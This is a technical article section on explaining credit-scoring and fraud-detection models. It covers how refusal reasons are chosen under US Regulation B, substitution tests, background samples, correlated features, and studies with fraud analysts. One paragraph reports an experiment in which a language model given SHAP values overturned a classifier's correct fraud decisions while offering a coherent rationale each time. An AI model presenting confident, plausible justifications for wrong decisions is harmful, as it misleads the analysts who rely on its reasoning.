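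### Switching off part of the network

Chanchal and colleagues try to avoid both substituting for the missing input and retraining the model. Their method, ConvAD, works on convolutional networks, which compute each value in a layer from a small window of the layer before. The analyst supplies the image and a map of the hidden pixels. After each convolutional layer, ConvAD checks what share of each value's window was visible and sets the value to zero if that share is at or below a threshold. The next layer then uses an updated map. In the experiments the threshold was zero, so ConvAD set values to zero only if their windows were completely hidden.

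ConvAD provably leaves the network's output unchanged when nothing is hidden, which answers the objection about explaining a different model. But the proof does not cover images with hidden regions, which are the only ones the test depends on. For those images, ConvAD sets internal values to zero, which is a form of zero ablation, and the network was never trained with blank areas inside its layers. The closest evidence comes from Hase and colleagues, who did something similar in a language model by blocking attention. Their method was among the best for models that had not been trained with removed words, but such training still improved accuracy a good deal.

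ConvAD also depends on the shape of the hidden region. Suppose a random 10% of the pixels remain visible and each window covers 3 by 3 positions. A window is completely hidden with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. After two layers, each value depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and the probability that all of them are hidden is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. After three layers it is below 1%, so ConvAD switches off almost nothing. Chanchal and colleagues call this mixing of visible and hidden regions leakage, and it is a much smaller problem for large solid regions, where it affects only the edges.

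In the comparison with fill colours described earlier, Chanchal and colleagues pasted each region from 150 images per dataset onto 100 plain backgrounds. ConvAD's advantage was as large as 62.5%. Only about 20% of regions pasted onto photographs of other objects preserved the answer, even when the search required the region to keep 90% of the original confidence. The researchers suggest that a plain background favours no class strongly, so a pasted region can change the prediction more easily.

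Some of ConvAD's improvement may come from the size of its regions. They were usually larger than those found with the best fill colour, by up to 19.5% for one network and dataset, and a larger piece of an object is easier to recognise on any background. The method requires no training, but the analyst needs access to the network's layers and so cannot use it on models available only through an interface.

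## Credit models and the reasons for refusal

In the United States, a lender's refusal letter must give reasons. The applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, so the lender can't use a retrained model to find them. One officially accepted method is to replace a value in the application with an average and see how the score changes. This works well for scorecards that add up points. Many lenders would like to use more flexible models, but with those the same test can produce reasons that depend on applications nobody could submit.

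### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send its decision, as Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*. A refusal letter must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them within 60 days. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

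The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment (the Bureau's example is the age of a car). The Bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of residence" is enough.

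Under these rules, a lender cannot substitute one reason for a closely related one. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score, a stable job and enough income, because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The answer was no, because the income was sufficient and the bank only doubted that it would continue. A test that wrongly attributes a model's decision to a correlated feature could likewise lead a lender to give the wrong reason.

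### Two averages that reverse the reasons

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 of the commentary describes two ways for a lender to choose reasons from a credit scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. The average can be for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

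The Bureau revised Regulation B in April 2026. According to the National Law Review, the main changes concerned unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The version that took effect on 21 July 2026 still includes the comment on choosing reasons, with both reference groups.

The two groups can put the reasons in a different order. Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 100, and an applicant scores 65:

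| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 30 | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 22 | 2 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 102 | 37 | 130 | 65 |

The main reason for refusal changes from existing debt to payment history when the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed instead of with everyone. People who only just pass tend to have large debts, so the applicant's debts stand out less among them. On a scorecard with a dozen factors, a similar swap between fourth and fifth place would change which reasons appear in the letter.

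Both orders are correct, but they answer different questions. The first comparison shows what separated the applicant from people who narrowly succeeded, which is probably closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. The second depends on who applies. If an advertising campaign attracts many people with no debts, the average score for debt rises, and debt moves up the list of reasons for everybody else although the scorecard has not changed. The Bureau allows lenders to calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it, so an applicant may also be compared with people who applied some years ago.

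### Why the method suits a scorecard

A scorecard gives points for each factor separately and adds them:

total score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where gⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points for the applicant's value of factor j. The shortfall on that factor is

shortfall on factor j = average of gⱼ in the reference group − gⱼ(xⱼ)

Changing one factor changes the total by the same amount whatever the other factors are. If the applicant's debt earned the average number of points instead of 15, the total would rise by the difference, even if nobody has that debt together with the applicant's payment history and job. Impossible combinations are therefore harmless here, for the same reason that shuffling correlated features is harmless in a linear model.

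The shortfalls also add up to the difference between the applicant's total and the reference group's, which is 37 or 65 points in the example. They equal the marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, because each factor in a sum contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which the factors are revealed.

As with any mean baseline, the lender has to average the points rather than the underlying values, because an applicant with average debt may not receive the average number of points.

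None of this guarantees that the scorecard has the right factors. In the payslip example, one lender could give 100 points for a job and another 100 points for a payslip. They would make the same decision about every past customer, but would give different reasons in their letters to a person with neither. Each letter would be accurate, because the rules require lenders to state the factors they scored, not the factors that cause people to default.

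### Loans that nobody could take out

A neural network does not assign points to each factor, so the lender has no factor scores to average. The lender can instead replace one of the applicant's values with a value from the reference group, rerun the network and treat the rise in the score as the shortfall. This would rely on the Bureau's allowance for methods with substantially similar results. It is hard to see how a lender could show that the results are similar, because the two approved methods start from factor scores.

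The choice of substitute matters a great deal. Suppose a lender offers only interest-free loans over 60 months, and its records list both the amount and the monthly repayment. An applicant wants 30,000 and would repay 500 a month, while the reference applicant borrowed 12,000 and repays 200 a month. If the lender replaces only the repayment, it creates a borrower who takes 30,000 and repays 200 a month. This borrower would still owe 18,000 when the loan ended, which the lender's terms don't allow.

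Let L be the loan and R the total of the 60 repayments, both in thousands. L and R are equal for every real application. The four networks below agree on every real application, and all give the applicant a score of 40 and the reference applicant a score of 76. The last three columns show the change in the applicant's score after each replacement.

| What the network computes | Replace the loan amount only | Replace the repayment only | Replace both |
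|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − 2L | +36 | 0 | +36 |
| 100 − 2 × the larger of L and R | 0 | 0 | +36 |
| 100 − 2 × the smaller of L and R | +36 | +36 | +36 |
| 100 − 4L + 2R | +72 | −36 | +36 |

In the second network, neither feature seems to matter on its own. If the applicant also lost five points for having been in their job only a short time, a lender that tested one feature at a time would give that as the main reason and omit the size of the loan, which lowered their score by 36 points. The commentary forbids this kind of omission. In the fourth network, the high repayment seems to have helped the applicant.

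Some lenders constrain a network so that its score can move in only one direction as a given feature rises. For example, a larger repayment can never improve the score. This constraint would rule out the fourth network but leave the other three, which still lead to different reasons for refusal. In the payslip example it would rule out none of the four models, because having a job or a payslip never worsens an applicant's score in any of them.

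Replacing both features together, for example by shuffling employment and the payslip jointly, gives the same 36 points for every network but does not identify which feature the network uses. If the lender has the first network and names both features in its letter, one of the stated reasons is a factor that the network never scored. Conditional sampling has the same drawback, since it would assign half of the attribution to repayment, which the network does not use. It could also divide a principal reason among so many related columns that none of them makes the top four.

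The cleanest fix is to remove the duplication before training. If the lender keeps the loan amount and drops the repayment, all four networks reduce to the same function and the test has one answer. Dropping a column loses no information when it follows exactly from another. The choice is harder when two columns overlap only partly, because dropping either may reduce accuracy.

### The Bank of England staff simulations

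Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, examined how common explanation methods perform when features partly overlap, as they typically do in financial data. Their June 2026 post, *Explainability in machine learning*, appeared on a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views. Cickovic and Serafino simulated two datasets, each with 50,000 cases and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a smaller number of stronger correlations. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

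They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (which adds up many small decision trees) and a neural network. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, and compared each ranking with the true ranking, which came from the weights used to generate the data. They repeated this 500 times.

Their measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For ten features it is

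rank agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 990

Agreement was close to 1 for all the methods when features were independent, but when features were correlated, the median agreement for the top ten typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In a ranking of ten features, an agreement of 0.8 means that a feature is typically about 1.8 places from its correct position, and 0.3 means about 3.4 places. In many runs, a true top-three feature fell far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect rose into the top ten.

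These results are a good reason not to infer how much a feature matters in the world from a single fitted model. They are weaker evidence about refusal letters, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model used. Suppose only income affects repayment, but a forest splits mostly on rent, which rises with income. A correct explanation of the forest would rank rent first. That ranking would count as an error in the simulation, but a lender using the forest would be right to name rent in its refusal letters.

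Agreement can therefore be low because the model learned a different function from the true one, because the method described the model badly, or because the method tested the model on off-distribution inputs. The linear regression could help to separate these causes. Hooker and Mentch proved that extrapolation cannot distort its permutation scores, so if its rankings deteriorated as much as the network's, most of the drop in agreement must have had another cause. It would have been easy to compare each linear ranking with the fitted weights as well as the true ones.

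Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation does serious damage. Their design can't establish this, because the correlated dataset also contained some strong correlations, which could account for much of the fall. In the ten-feature simulation by Hooker and colleagues, the effect of weak correlations faded as the number of cases grew. A third dataset with only weak correlations would have shown whether they do serious damage on their own.

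They consider conditional versions of SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use. They recommend sorting features into groups, such as credit behaviour or stability, and explaining the model at the level of the group. This keeps related features together, as replacing the loan and the repayment together did. But a refusal letter has to be specific, and "credit behaviour" would tell an applicant very little. A lender could find the group that lost the applicant the most points and then look within it for the factors to name, though the second step would again separate related features.

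### Changing one answer on the form

Cickovic and Serafino suggest moving beyond importance scores to structured "what if" tests, also called counterfactual tests. These tests suit refused applicants, but how useful the results are depends on how realistic the altered application is.

Consider an applicant who earns 24,000 and owes 12,000. The lender's model has one column for income and another for debt as a share of income, and it computes

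score = income in thousands − 100 × debt as a share of income

with a pass mark of 0. The applicant scores 24 − 50 = −26. An analyst who raises the income to 36,000 and changes nothing else gets 36 − 50 = −14, and concludes that the applicant would still fail. But the debt share of 0.5 now implies a debt of 18,000. The applicant's actual debt of 12,000 would be a third of the new income, so the score would be 36 − 33.3 = 2.7, which is a pass.

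The model here is linear, and many people earn 36,000 and owe half of it, so nothing in this test is off-distribution, but the altered application describes a different person. The analyst can avoid this by recalculating every column that depends on the one they changed. This works for columns that follow from a formula, but not for events that tend to happen together, such as a rise in income that comes from changing employers and resets the applicant's time in their job to zero. Whether to change the time-in-job column too depends on how this applicant expects to earn more.

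A what-if test can also give the right advice for a poor reason. Suppose the refused applicant with no job and no payslip finds work and applies again before the first payday. No past customer had a job but no payslip, so the network's output may depend on the random seed used in training. If the network would accept the new application, telling the applicant so is correct, because the off-distribution output is the decision they would get. The lender has more cause to worry than the applicant, because it would be lending without evidence of how such people repay.

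The main reasons for a refusal are not necessarily good advice either. In the scorecard example, the applicant needs 35 more points to reach the pass mark of 100. Matching the payment history of people who just passed would add 20 points, and matching their debt would add 15, so the two changes are enough together but not alone. Matching the average debt of all applicants would add 35 points, which is enough by itself. A letter that lists "payment history" and "existing debt" contains none of this information, and American rules do not require the lender to include it.

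European law may give applicants more. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person in this position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not sufficient. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data about them would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the company's interest against the applicant's.

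The Court in effect suggests a what-if test but leaves open which differences to try, and a company with a flexible model could choose among many. For the customer in the example, raising income with the debt share held fixed could give the opposite answer to raising it with the debt itself held fixed. The requirement to explain what the company did with the data is a reason to test the deployed model rather than a simplified copy. It seems equally important that the altered data describe a person who could exist, since otherwise the customer would learn how the model treats a case that is irrelevant to their own.

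### Flipping sex

The same kind of test usually can't detect discrimination in American credit scores. The auditor would change an applicant's sex, leave everything else alone and look for a different decision, but a lawful scoring system has no column for sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau allows a qualifying system to use age, so long as it does not count against elderly applicants, but none of the other characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination.

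A model with no column for sex can still approve men and women at different rates. Suppose a model approves everybody who earns more than 30,000, and that 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants earn that much. Flipping sex would change no decisions, but the approval rates would differ by 15 percentage points. Cickovic and Serafino mention the 2019 dispute over the Apple Card, when women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles although gender was not an explicit input. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

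To study such effects with a what-if test, the auditor would have to decide which other columns would differ if the applicant were of the other sex, such as whether to remove a career break or raise the income. The answers depend on the labour market, not the model, so the auditor needs a theory of how sex affects each column. The test will miss the effect if the auditor changes too few columns, and will mostly reflect the auditor's own assumptions if they change too many. Comparing outcomes for real groups of applicants avoids the need for invented ones, but it cannot by itself separate the model's effect from differences that existed before anyone applied.

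The legal importance of such a gap also changed in April 2026, when the Bureau removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could count as discrimination because of its results. The National Law Review reports that, under a new comment, neutral criteria are banned only if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and were designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people on that basis. A substitution test can help to show that a column acts as a proxy, but it cannot establish what the designer intended.

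Age is the one protected characteristic that an auditor can change directly, but changing it can easily produce an impossible applicant. To check whether a network penalises a 68-year-old for their age, the auditor might set the age to 30 and keep the other columns. If the applicant has spent 35 years with the same employer, the altered applicant would have started work five years before birth. The test would still be sound for a scorecard, because the points for age do not depend on the job. For a network, the auditor would do better to test only ages that are possible given the rest of the application, or to compare real applicants of different ages who are otherwise alike.

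These tests examine only the model. Some lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgment, and the Bureau notes that unequal treatment can enter at that stage even if the score is objective. The reasons in the letter must also come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the network and a loan officer then refuses them, experiments on the network can't reveal the reason. The same applies when an application is rejected automatically under a fixed rule, such as one against recent bankruptcy.

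### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators issued new guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaces a 2011 document, SR 11-7. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers traditional statistical models and AI models such as credit scoring networks, but not generative AI or AI agents.

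The regulators mention interpretability once in the guidance, saying that when a bank checks whether a model is conceptually sound, examining the underlying theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. They do not specify which measures to use, what to substitute for a removed input, or how to check for off-distribution error. A bank could report permutation scores for a network with strongly correlated inputs and still follow the guidance as written, although the regulators expect users of a model to understand its limitations.

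The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Regulation B, by contrast, requires a lender to give accurate reasons even when its model makes them hard to find. Lenders that follow the Bureau's commentary in good faith are protected from civil liability. This gives them a strong incentive to use one of the two approved comparisons, and perhaps to keep using the kind of scorecard for which those comparisons work.

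On 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave what he described as his fourth speech in a year to focus entirely on AI (Barr, 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he said that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", and that the risk of AI reinforcing biases in consumer lending needs to fall. Most of the dangers he listed concerned trading, cyberattacks and bank runs, and his remarks on lending did not cover how a bank should explain a refusal.

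The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or method from the bank that buys it, but still expects the bank to develop an understanding of the model and check that it remains accurate. The bank can usually submit altered applications and observe the scores. Without the training data, though, it may not know which combinations of applicant details the model was trained on, and so which of its test cases are off-distribution. Its past applications are a partial substitute, since a combination that appears in none of them is a warning that the score may be unreliable.

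## Fraud models and rare cases

Fraud models share the difficulties of credit models and add two more. Frauds are rare, and analysts calculate many of a payment's features from the same few numbers. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a bank model with both difficulties. The model scores about 4.2 million card payments a day, of which roughly 0.08% turn out to be fraudulent. Its 87 features include the number of payments and the total spent over the past hour, day and week.

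### Comparison with an ordinary payment

SHAP and similar methods take their substitute values from a background sample, a set of reference cases such as 100 past payments. If 5 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no frauds. At the bank's lower fraud rate, the chance is 92%.

Almost every substitute therefore comes from a legitimate payment, and the explanation shows why this payment scored higher than an ordinary one. It may not show which features the model needs to tell a fraud from an unusual but honest payment. Suppose a model adds 3 points for a new device and 2 for a foreign merchant. New devices appear in 2% of legitimate payments and 60% of frauds, and foreign merchants in 5% and 20%. For a payment with both, the marginal Shapley value of each feature is its points times the share of the background sample without it:

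| Background sample | New device | Foreign merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payments only | 2.94 | 1.90 |
| Half legitimate, half fraud | 2.07 | 1.75 |
| Frauds only | 1.20 | 1.60 |

The order reverses when the background contains only frauds, because a new device is common among them. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), a study of clinical data, argues for balancing the two classes. For fraud, balancing would bring in more frauds, but it would also change the comparison, so an analyst should balance the classes because they want the new comparison, not as a technical correction.

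Permutation importance shuffles a column, which gives nearly every fraud a value from a legitimate payment, but the average loss may hardly change because frauds are so rare. Even if the model then missed every fraud, those misses would add only 0.5 percentage points to its overall error rate. Many fraud studies therefore report the AUROC, usually shortened to AUC, which compares frauds with legitimate payments in pairs and so does not depend on how rare fraud is.

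### One payment in six columns

In this invented record, the counts and totals include the payment itself:

| Column | Flagged payment | Only the amount replaced | Amount replaced, totals recalculated | All six taken from another payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 400 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hours since previous payment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Payments in past hour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spent in past hour | 400 | 400 | 30 | 30 |
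| Payments in past 24 hours | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Spent in past 24 hours | 460 | 460 | 90 | 75 |

Replacing only the amount creates a customer who made one payment of 30 in the past hour and spent 400. Now suppose that the model treats earlier spending in the same hour as a warning sign:

risk = amount + 2 × (spent in past hour − amount)

The flagged payment has a risk of 400. Replacing only the amount raises the risk to 30 + 2 × 370 = 770, because the model responds as if the customer had already spent 370 that hour. This result suggests that the large amount made the payment look safer. Also recalculating the totals lowers the risk to 30.

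*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (Hieu, 2023), a student dissertation that uses simulated payments, swaps dependent features in this way. The features include a payment's amount and its difference from another payment by the same customer. If a customer pays 500 after paying 20, the difference is 480. Replacing the 500 with 30 but keeping the difference implies an earlier payment of −450.

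Fraud can sometimes be detected from the arithmetic relationship between columns. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, studied PaySim, a simulated dataset of 6.4 million mobile payments. The sender's balance fell by the amount of the payment, to within one currency unit, in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate payments. Sharma attributes this difference to the simulator. If a test reduced the amount of a fraud from 1,000 to 200 without changing the balances, the match would disappear and the payment would look legitimate. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the model had flagged the payment because it was large. Sharma removed the column that recorded the mismatch and both of the sender's balance columns, because a tree-based model could reconstruct the mismatch from the amount and the balances.

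### Synthetic frauds in the background sample

Developers often add synthetic frauds to give a model more examples. SMOTE, a common method, picks two similar real frauds and creates a new one between them. Uddin and Aziz (2026) warn in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* that if developers add synthetic frauds before splitting the data into training and test sets, these cases can enter the background sample and distort the explanations.

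The study used the IEEE-CIS dataset, which contains 590,540 online card purchases from the company Vesta, of which 20,663 (3.5%) are frauds. Balancing the classes would require adding 549,214 synthetic frauds. A random background sample of 100 payments from the balanced data would contain about 50 legitimate payments, 48 synthetic frauds and 2 real frauds. The analyst would unintentionally be comparing each payment with a population that is half fraud.

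Synthetic cases can also have inconsistent features. For example, one fraud might have 2 recent payments totalling 100, an average of 50, and another might have 10 payments totalling 2,000, an average of 200. The case halfway between them has 6 payments, a total of 1,050 and an average of 125, but 1,050 divided by 6 is 175. Every such case is labelled "fraud", so the model could learn to treat inconsistent totals and averages as a sign of fraud. A substitution that makes them inconsistent would then raise the score for that reason alone.

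Uddin and Aziz added synthetic cases only to the training data, after the split, which kept them out of the test set. To keep them out of the background sample too, the analyst must draw that sample from real payments, not the enlarged training set. More elaborate generators may not solve the problem. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) covers patterns in the timing and speed of payments and links between accounts. In *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Han and Wu (2026) report a negative result from supplementing the IEEE-CIS data with cases made by CTGAN, a neural network that generates table rows.

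### Removing groups of columns from the IEEE-CIS data

Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, removed whole groups of columns from the same dataset and retrained the model each time:

| Uddin's name for the group | Columns | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network and account linkage | C1–C14, D1–D15 | −0.0294 |
| Velocity and timing | M1–M9, amount, calculated timing features | −0.0046 |
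| Device and identity | id_01–id_38, device type, device information | +0.0010 |

Uddin and Aziz report the largest fall for an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences. Uddin reports an AUC of 0.9205 for the full LSTM. From that baseline, the fall would raise the share of fraud–legitimate pairs the model ranks in the wrong order from about 8 to 11 in every 100.

Uddin calls the account-linkage columns the primary causal signal of fraud and presents the experiment as a causal check on SHAP. The experiment supports a narrower causal claim, that this training procedure produces a less accurate model without these columns. Deleting a column changes what a model can learn, but it doesn't test what causes fraud. A thief who uses a stolen card many times in a day raises the payment counts, so the counts may help predict fraud because they are a consequence of it. Like other retraining tests,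 the experiment also doesn't measure how much the original model used the columns.

The group's name is also doubtful. *SilIF* (2026) describes C1–C14 as counts and D1–D15 as time gaps, so removing them together cannot show whether an effect comes from links between accounts or from timing. Uddin lists 29 columns in this group but gives its size as 34. Vesta anonymised most of the columns, which makes such labels hard to check. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) leaves IEEE-CIS out of its SHAP analysis for this reason.

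Uddin takes the rise of 0.0010 as confirmation that the account columns already contain most of the device information. But the device columns may just contain little information, and several of them are mostly empty. The rise could also be chance, since the LSTM's AUC in Uddin and Aziz's experiments had a standard deviation of 0.0031 across five splits of the data. Removing both groups together would help to decide, because if the account columns do duplicate the device information, removing both should lower the AUC clearly more than removing the account columns alone.

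As in the payslip example, the original model may have used a feature even if retraining without it barely changes the score. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of network intrusions, XGBoost's importance measure ranked a feature called Number highly. Retraining without it changed the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by only −0.000023.

The two papers also report different AUCs for the LSTM, 0.9205 in Uddin and 0.8445 in Uddin and Aziz, although both use IEEE-CIS test sets of 118,108 payments. This gap of 0.076 is more than twice the largest effect of removing a group. When tested on later payments, the LSTM lost 0.0626 in one paper and 0.0019 in the other. Differences in training may explain some of this, but the removal tests need repeating before a bank relies on their results.

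Uddin and Aziz also masked the features that SHAP ranked highest, without retraining. Masking 5 features lowered the LSTM's score by 0.5532, masking 10 lowered it by 0.0672, and masking 15 lowered it by 0.1333. Lost information alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because masking more features should not restore performance. Off-distribution error is a plausible cause. If the figures are falls in AUC, as the paper's text indicates, the largest fall leaves an AUC of at most 0.4468, which is below chance. However, the measure is unclear, because the paper also reports a negative value for the remaining AUC, which is impossible.

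In a stability test, XGBoost's SHAP rankings scored 0.9912 out of 1 and the LSTM's scored 0.4962. These scores came from redrawing the payments to be explained 30 times, so a high score doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same with a different background sample.

### Experiments with fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to judge payments that an online retailer's model was uncertain about. Half of the payments were fraudulent. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the payment data alone, 51.0% when they also saw the model's score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% when they saw an explanation as well. The improvement from adding an explanation to the score was not statistically significant.

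Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, new payments and the real fraud rate of 15%. At that rate, approving every payment would be 85% accurate, which was better than the analysts did under any condition, so the researchers measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as more costly than a blocked customer. They also included fake explanations, which listed random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

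| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 |

Compared with the score alone, the real explanations did not significantly change the revenue lost, but they made the analysts slower and more confident. The analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. The comparison between explanation methods is weak because there were only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order. The fake explanations came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

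Sharma gave SHAP values to a language model instead of a person, along with tools to look up related accounts and similar cases. On a balanced sample of uncertain payments, the language model was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the classifier alone. When it disagreed with the classifier, it usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale each time.

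None of these experiments varied the background sample, so a better one might still help. Jesus and colleagues gave LIME a random background sample of 100,000 training payments. The retailer approved 82.1% of payments automatically, so most of those in the sample were probably ones that no analyst would review. Payments that looked suspicious but that analysts had cleared might be a more useful background sample. But if analysts do about as well with random features as with real explanations, they may not use a better explanation either.

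### Changing whole groups together

Replacing all six columns of the invented record with values from another payment keeps them arithmetically consistent and lowers the risk from 400 to 30. As with the loan and its repayment, the test does not show which column mattered. An American bank reporting suspicious activity to the authorities has to describe the specific behaviour, so an explanation such as "unusual spending" would not be much use.

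Swapping a group of columns together can also produce values that contradict the columns outside the group. Uddin puts the time gaps D1–D15 in one group and other timing features in another, so swapping only one of these groups could produce two incompatible histories. Larger groups break fewer links between columns but give less specific answers, and swapping every column just produces another payment. Taking the substitutes from the same customer's earlier payments would preserve more of the links, but in the IEEE-CIS training data that *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* uses, the median card identifier has only four payments. Grouping also doesn't solve the problem of rarity, since substitute values taken from a randomly chosen payment still almost always come from a legitimate one.

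Because a bank holds the original payment log, it can also change the amount of one payment or delete an earlier one, then rerun the code that calculates the features. This produces the recalculated column in the example and tests a specific event while keeping the totals consistent. Outsiders cannot do this with IEEE-CIS because they have only the anonymised results of such calculations. Like RelShap, editing the log rules out impossible records but still allows improbable ones, such as 50 payments of 400 within an hour.
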